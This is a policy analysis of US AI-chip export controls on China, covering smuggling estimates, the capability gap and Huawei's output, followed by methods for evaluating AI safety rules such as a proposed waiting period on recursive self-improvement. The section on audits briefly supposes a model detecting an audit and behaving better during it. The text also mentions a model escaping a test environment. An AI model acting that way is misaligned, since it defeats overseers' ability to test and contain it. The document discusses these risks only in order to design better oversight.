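Export controls on AI chips limit what developers can buy, whereas most AI laws and pledges govern how developers behave. This makes the controls the closest AI counterpart to nuclear suppliers' export limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. To enforce such a regime, governments would have to know what buyers do with chips after the sale, whether chips are being rerouted through a third country, and whether banned customers are renting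 computing power instead of buying chips. The controls themselves provide no way to check any of this, and AI chips have no equivalent of the international inspectors that nuclear exporters can rely on.

### Four years of changing rules

Most of the chips at issue come from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. The sources for the main changes in the table are *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, and *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

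| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends them to more chips |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
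| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restrictions, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | BIS starts reviewing exports of the stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| May 2026 | BIS states that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips in overseas data centres |

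Conditions on H200 exports include independent testing and safeguards against remote use, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The May 2026 guidance addressed a gap that, according to Quartz (2026), had opened a year earlier when the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS said the licence requirement had existed since 2023.

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the customer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain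 one.

The controls have been reversed so many times that no one can estimate their effect as if they were a single measure. The H20 ban, for example, lasted about three months. Training a large model can take longer than that, so comparing Chinese models from just before and just after the ban would reveal little.

### What the controls are for

The US government wants Chinese developers to have less computing power, so that they build weaker models and the Chinese military adopts advanced AI more slowly. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls' real target has always been AI, and that analysts who follow only the chip industry miss this. But the evidence is strongest on chips and weakest on military use. BIS (2026) described a narrower purpose for the November rule, which was to stop companies from getting around existing limits by renting chips abroad, and the rule could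 achieve that without making any model weaker.

Weaker Chinese models would not necessarily make AI safer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained. Nobody can recall the copies once they are released. A slightly weaker model that anyone can download and modify may do more harm than a stronger one behind a company's safeguards. Slower Chinese progress might give American developers time to be careful, but they might use that time only to extend their lead.

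### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would perform the same number of operations. Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in China, including chips China made itself, and 72 percent is in the United States.

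Smuggling may account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock. Judging by the totals, the ownership figure seems to exclude these chips. If it does, adding them would raise China's share to more than 8 percent.

China's falling share could reflect effective controls, but American companies' enormous spending on data centres would lower it too. The data are also incomplete. The database of known machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) captured only 10 to 20 percent of China's estimated computing power. The researchers suspect that American restrictions gave Chinese owners a reason to publish less about their machines, especially if they were using smuggled chips.

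### Smuggled chips

In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Researchers have since tried to estimate how many chips were smuggled.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
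| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch used two methods. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers sold banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold, which gave 700,000.

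Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may not be in China.

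The share of smuggling that is detected is even less certain. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Across that range, the estimate of total smuggling varies by a factor of eight.

The three estimates in the table broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its figure from that of CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from the CNAS study. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the CNAS researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

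Trade statistics provide separate evidence on whether restricted chips reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for Taiwan and concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The mismatch alone would not show this, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it sends them, and many servers are legal to export. The paper's price data are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

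The controls don't stop all smuggling, but they make smuggled chips more expensive. In one case that Epoch AI lists, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a markup that would roughly halve the number of chips a developer could buy on a fixed budget.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. On this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own set of tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026).

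In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

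That claim was too strong. The British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below that of the most recent leading models. Hacking is also closer to military use than most of what general indexes measure. Observers also tend to announce that a gap has closed just after a major Chinese release, when it is narrowest. If Chinese developers matched each American advance four months late but released models only every six months, the measured gap would swing between four and ten months with no change in the underlying pace.

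### Why the gap does not measure the effect

As with nuclear weapons, judging the effect of the controls requires estimating what would have happened without them, in this case how large the gap between Chinese and American models would have been. Epoch AI's comparison of those models starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it doesn't show the gap beforehand. Even a good baseline would not be enough to determine the controls' effect, because Chinese developers have had several other ways to keep up.

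Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was still using memory it had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and that these stocks would run out in 2026. The limits on foreign memory may therefore take years to have their full effect.

Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, mostly legally until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates don't count those chips. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. So a count of chips in China understates what Chinese developers can use, and until recently the controls restricted ownership much more than access.

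Chinese-made chips are a weaker substitute for some of the missing imports. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that these chips were scattered among many developers and prone to defects, which made large training runs much harder.

More efficient training also lets a developer build a capable model with fewer or less powerful chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made to comply with the first controls. A shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek to find efficiencies it would otherwise have missed. If so, the controls caused some of the progress that made them look ineffective. But developers everywhere want to cut training costs, so DeepSeek might have found the same efficiencies anyway.

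Finally, Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. When an American company releases a better model, its Chinese rivals also get better answers to train on, whatever chips they have.

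An invented example shows how misleading the gap can be. Suppose the effective computing power behind leading models grows tenfold a year. A developer's lag is then:

lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

Suppose also that American developers have seven times as much computing power as Chinese developers with the controls and would have twice as much without them, and that distillation helps Chinese developers as much as doubling their computing power would.

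| | Lag without the controls | Lag with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 3.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Distillation | 0 months | 6.5 months |

The controls add 6.5 months to the gap in both rows. But someone who saw the gap shrink from 10.1 to 6.5 months as distillation spread might well conclude that the controls were failing.

### Two readings of Kimi K3

K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best American models after nearly four years of restrictions. This could mean that the controls failed, or that Moonshot would have done even better with free access to chips.

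*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, says that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios speaks for a government that wants to defend its policy, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. But if he is right, K3 is poor evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American chips. It would show that chips still matter and that enforcement was weak, which would support closing gaps in the controls. The case for dropping the controls would be much stronger if Moonshot had reached the same level on domestic chips alone.

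Other reports also suggest that chips are still scarce in China. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that DeepSeek had begun cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for free users. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for more of Nvidia's restricted chips for its next model. Both fit the view that the controls are limiting Chinese companies' access to chips, but they are weak evidence on their own, because American companies also limit heavy users and want more chips.

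The most helpful evidence would be records of how much computing power went into each Chinese model and where it came from. If Chinese models consistently scored about as well as American models trained with the same amount of computing power, a shortage of chips would explain most of the gap between the two countries' models. The price of restricted chips in China is easier to observe. Buyers should keep paying a large premium for these chips if the controls matter, but the premium should shrink if domestic chips are good enough.

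The November rule creates another test, because it should hurt Chinese developers that rent chips abroad more than those that rely on chips in China. If the two groups were progressing at similar rates before the rule and the renters fall behind in 2027, that would be good evidence that the rule had an effect. A slowdown across all Chinese developers would be harder to interpret, because American companies have also been tightening their defences against distillation.

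### Moonshot's forecast

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is unusually useful evidence because it is a conditional forecast from a company the policy is meant to slow. It implies that overseas chips let Moonshot make about four major releases in two years instead of two at most.

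Readers cannot tell whether the forecast's unnamed sources saw an internal plan or heard a pessimistic guess. A company may exaggerate the harm to get a rule weakened, or play it down to reassure investors. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule requires licences only above a threshold, and some data centres may obtain licences or find ways around the rule.

A long wait for Kimi K4 would not prove the forecast right either. Chen reports that Moonshot planned to make K4 significantly larger than K3, so it might have taken more than six months anyway. Even if the interval between releases doubled, the gap would not necessarily double, since a later model may be a bigger step forward.

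A delay at the Chinese developer Z.ai shows how hard it will be to assign causes. Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One source told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why the model was already late. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times its size.

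### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign of harm to innovation. Companies affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents.

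That is the closest thing to an econometric test of the controls, and it is weak support for the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the result without saying which companies served as the comparison group. Chinese chipmakers not yet subject to the controls would be a poor comparison, because they could expect to be next and were eligible for many of the same subsidies. Spending and patents also measure effort more than success, since a company that loses its foreign suppliers has to spend more on research even if it falls further behind.

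The main reply is that Huawei cannot make enough chips. IFP, an American think tank, attributes this to separate controls on chipmaking machines, and argues that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sold. After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, China restricted imports of the chip, which supports IFP's argument about demand. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also argues for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

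Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

These numbers allow a rough test of the backfire argument. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, a much stronger claim than critics make, China could have matched Huawei's entire 2026 output by buying 4 percent of Nvidia's. So the controls have almost certainly deprived China of more computing power so far than they have led it to create.

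The argument is harder to dismiss over a longer period. Like Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, the controls may have made their target more determined. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced manufacturing, but its first AI chip to use the technique is not due until 2030. If the technique works, historians will have to ask whether Huawei would have developed it as soon if Nvidia had been free to sell its chips in China.

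## How can an AI safety policy be set up so that its effect can be judged?

Governments can learn more about an AI safety policy if they decide how to evaluate it before it starts. Researchers who study the Nonproliferation Treaty have to rely on whatever comparisons and records happen to exist. For an AI rule that begins in 2027, governments can record a baseline, choose a comparison group and state in advance what result would count as failure.

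### How AI differs from the nuclear case

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so researchers will have even fewer cases to compare than they had with nuclear programmes. Developers also replace their models so quickly that a three-year study could judge a rule by its effect on systems nobody uses any more. Most developers are private firms, which can withhold evidence as a trade secret. Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, whereas every new nuclear state needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium.

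AI safety policy also has no agreed event that counts as failure. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but experts could argue for years about whether a model's escape from a test environment meant that a safety law had failed.

AI is easier to study in one respect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems produce extensive logs of their work, which make that work easier to audit than the same work done by people.

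Unlike the early nuclear forecasts, forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. In a 2021 contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters expected the best model of mid-2022 to solve about 13 percent of competition mathematics problems in a test set. It solved 50 percent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent surprise at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The most bullish member had given even odds that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After new evidence of faster progress in November 2026, every member thought it would probably arrive in 2027. It hasn't arrived yet, so the older forecasts may still prove right.

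A forecast that puts a dangerous capability too late can hide a policy's effect. Suppose forecasters expect the capability in December 2028, but it would arrive in July 2027 without the policy, and the policy delays it to September 2027. Judged against the forecast, the policy seems to have brought the capability forward by 15 months.

Forecasts of harm could still be too high if analysts repeat the nuclear forecasters' mistake by assuming that attackers will use every model that could help them.

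### Forecasts recorded in advance

One way to get a baseline is to collect conditional forecasts before the decision. Officials define the policy, the outcome and the date precisely enough for a stranger to score the result. Forecasters estimate the probability of the outcome if the government adopts the policy and if it doesn't, and an independent body stores both estimates. Afterwards, only the forecast for the option the government chose can be scored. Confidence in the other forecast has to rest on the forecasters' record on similar questions.

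Even perfect forecasters can give a misleading pair of numbers, because governments tend to adopt safety laws when danger is rising. In this invented example, calm and alarming years are equally likely, and the law halves the risk in both kinds of year.

| | Calm year | Alarming year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the law | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a serious AI incident without the law | 10% | 40% |
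| Chance of a serious AI incident with the law | 5% | 20% |

A forecaster who knew all these figures, but not which kind of year was coming, would put the risk at 17 percent if the law passes and 16 percent if it fails. The law would appear slightly harmful because it is more likely to pass in an alarming year. Asking forecasters just before the vote reduces the problem, since by then they know most of what the legislators know. Another remedy is to ask them what would happen if a lottery decided whether the law took effect.

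### Staggered starts and random audits

A regulator can create a comparison group by starting a rule at different times for different developers. It measures every developer, draws lots to decide who must comply first, and compares the groups before the rest have to comply. The lottery makes this comparison fairer than one based on the EU's staggered deadlines for high-risk AI, which lawmakers set by type of product.

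Suppose six companies will have to let outsiders test the models they use internally, and a lottery decides which three start in January and which three start in July. There are 20 ways to choose the first three. Even if the rule has no effect, the lottery has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the three best performers, so the clearest possible result could still be a coincidence. With four companies, split evenly, the chance is 1 in 6. Drawing lots for each model instead of each company would provide more cases, but a company will probably apply what it learns from testing one model to the next. Companies with a later date may also prepare early, as in the EU, which could make the rule's effect harder to detect.

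Random audits can measure how often companies follow a rule, which is narrower than measuring the rule's effect. If a law requires companies to monitor their AI agents, an auditor can visit without notice on randomly chosen days, check each day's logs and publish every result, including those that show no failures. If a company's monitoring fails on 10 percent of days, 20 such checks have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one failure.

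To find out whether audits change behaviour, a regulator also has to vary how likely they are. The economist Benjamin Olken did this in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 percent cut missing spending by eight percentage points. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories normally hired their own auditors, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors then reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

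AI audits can fail in ways that road audits can't. A model may detect an audit and behave better during it, and an auditor who reads only the logs will miss anything the company's software did not record.

### Thresholds and weighted baselines

Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Models just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so a researcher can compare how many in each group had outside testing before release and attribute any difference to the rule.

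Comparing models just above and just below the threshold is misleading if developers stay under it on purpose. Suppose ten developers plan models slightly above the threshold, and five of them already use outside testers. The other five shorten their training runs to avoid the rule. Every model just above the threshold now has outside testing and no model just below it does, although the rule caused none of this testing. Researchers should therefore check whether an unusual number of models sit just under the threshold. A cluster there would make the comparison unreliable, but it would also be evidence that the rule changed behaviour, though not in the way policymakers wanted. The comparison is also limited because few models fall near any threshold, and the result may not apply to the largest models, which are far above it.

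When a rule binds a single company or state, researchers can estimate what would have happened without it by using a weighted average of unaffected companies or states. They choose the weights so that the average matches the regulated company or state before the rule, then check whether the two diverge afterwards. Alberto Abadie and colleagues used this method, called synthetic control, to study California's 1988 tobacco programme. They estimated that by 2000 the programme had cut annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person.

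In the invented scores below, only company A has to follow a new safety rule, which starts after the second year.

| Safety test score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 50 | 66 |
| Company B | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Company C | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Two-thirds B, one-third C | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The estimated effect is six points. This estimate will be too low if B and C copy A's new methods or hire its staff, both of which are common in AI. The method also works less well for the leading company, because a weighted average of the other companies cannot exceed the highest of them.

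### Checks and preserved records

Researchers can check any of these designs by also tracking an outcome that the policy should not affect but that would respond to the same outside influences. They choose this outcome before the policy starts. For example, if a law requires stronger safeguards against help with biological weapons, they might also track how often models refuse to write fraudulent emails. If both improve equally, general progress in training is a more likely cause than the law. The check fails if the law affects both outcomes without the researchers knowing. A company might respond to the law by improving a single filter that covers both weapons and fraud, and researchers could then mistake the law's effect for general progress.

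Historians could say the most about the countries that opened their archives. AI companies could deliberately preserve similar evidence. Before each major release, a company could record the planned date, the unresolved safety concerns and the reasons for its decision, then leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian for investigators to open later. A memo in which staff complained that a law had forced a two-month delay would be very strong evidence that the law had an effect.

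An opposing lawyer may later use such memos against a company, which gives companies a reason not to write them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes standard legal advice against putting dangers in writing for this reason. It concludes that the law has to require documentation, and argues that courts should be able to compare developers' records. That would strengthen accountability but could also make the records less candid. Sealing some of them for several years might be a reasonable compromise.

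### Restraint without a rule

A baseline also has to allow for restraint that would have happened anyway. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who fear advanced AI should seriously consider trying to prevent or delay it, instead of only racing to build a safer version first. Her research group, AI Impacts, has since looked for precedents. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others.

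One case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has deployed it on a large scale. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has also studied nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

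These cases are good evidence that a large potential benefit does not make a technology inevitable, but weaker evidence about how AI developers would behave without regulation. Most of the benefit of geoengineering would go to the whole world, so no single country has a strong incentive to pay for it, while an AI company can sell what it builds. Nuclear power and medical trials are heavily regulated, so the restraint there was not purely voluntary. We also can't tell how often people resist technologies from a collection of resisted ones, because it leaves out the technologies they pursued.

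### A worked example: the waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists it as one of five principles for legislation, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security researchers can use the new model immediately.

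The policy works only if companies keep the new model out of capability research, this slows the research, and people use the extra time to make AI safer. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described the aim as letting risk prevention keep up.

The slowdown will probably be modest, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. If researchers can use the new model immediately, they do 144 days' worth of work at the old speed in one cycle. With a 60-day wait they do 132, or 8 percent less, and with a 14-day wait about 2 percent less. These figures exclude compounding, since each delay also postpones later models.

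The best baseline is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. An 8 percent slowdown would be undetectable in figures this uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not easily repeat the measurement in a year.

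Forecasters have already put conditional forecasts on record.

| Forecast | Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

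The last row comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so the agreement between their results is not independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

The dates when the milestones arrive won't be enough to test these forecasts. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption in a similar model, about how quickly AI learns to judge which research has real value. That moved the arrival of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, with no waiting period in either case. The 20-month difference is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from the policy.

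The proposed range of 60 to 90 days allows a better comparison. For each new model, the agency could choose at random between a 60-day and a 90-day wait. From day 61 to day 90, some companies would then be using their newest model for capability research and others would not. If five companies each trained three such models a year, one year would provide 15 cases. If research speed normally varied by about 20 percent between cases, a 20 percent difference between the two groups would be roughly twice its standard error, which is just about detectable.

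The baseline must also include what companies already do voluntarily. If Anthropic would have kept its 14-day wait anyway, a law requiring a 60-day wait adds only 46 days for that company.

**Indicators.** Chan and colleagues propose several measures that would suit this policy, including how companies divide their computing power, how researchers spend their time and how often AI-made errors get past human review. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Staff surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

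| Step | What to measure | Result that would count against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep the new model out of capability research | Access logs, which auditors check on random days | The model does capability work under another label |
| Research slows | Progress on a fixed set of research tasks from day 61 to day 90 | Companies still waiting progress as fast as the others |
| Safety work catches up | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch before the wait ends | Reviewers catch no more errors than they did before the policy |

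The agency should decide in advance what result would count as failure. In the example above, an estimated slowdown of zero after two years would rule out a true slowdown of more than about 14 percent. The agency could then lengthen the wait or drop it. But if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI research would be automated before the two years were up, so the agency would have to act on weaker evidence.

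An evaluation plan has to say who decides whether a threshold has been reached, and on what data, because people can disagree about this even when the threshold was defined in advance. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company said in November that it might "imminently" reach this point. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that it already had.

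Anthropic changed several things at once. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Michael Parekh's newsletter (2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved, and had paused general releases of new frontier models. If Anthropic's progress slows in 2027, any of these changes could be the cause, as could a shortage of chips.

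Safety research is exempt from the wait, so it provides a partial comparison for capability research. If both slow down during the wait, something other than the wait is probably responsible. The comparison is imperfect while staff are moving between the two.

Companies could also avoid the rule without breaking it. They might release many small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last, or use an unfinished version of a model before the clock starts. A sudden rise in small upgrades would be a warning sign, like a cluster of models just under a computing threshold.

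Even a measurable effect may be too small to matter. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but they estimate that a 60-day wait would add about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add at most 84 days, and calls the offer inadequate. Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. If these forecasts are right, the wait could pass every test in the table and still add much less than a year of delay, unless other measures added more.

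### How much evidence should come first?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. They called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, and for a plan for which policies to adopt under different future conditions. Restrictions burden developers, and those based on a mistaken theory may not make anyone safer.

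Casper and colleagues replied that this demand can become a reason for delay, as it did when tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research. They also argued that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and unprecedented disasters leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded. Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 17 authors had business ties that the article did not disclose.

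Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules and consider the burden small.

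That argument is strong, but process rules probably have greater downsides than it implies. A badly designed rule could even make the evidence worse, as California's law may have done by encouraging vaguer promises.

The two sides have since moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, this time disclosing their business ties, wrote that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as respond to it. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also suggested agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which policies, so that people who disagree about the risks could still agree on a plan. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take a leading role in settling what the evidence shows.

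The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules, such as Amodei's waiting period, which restricts what a company may do with a finished model. Access logs and random audits are process rules, so a government could require them now, before it decides on the waiting period, and they would supply the baseline that a later evaluation needs. The clearest evidence for a waiting period would be a model improving its successors faster than people can check them, but that evidence might come too late to act on. A short, reversible waiting period should therefore need less proof than a permanent ban.
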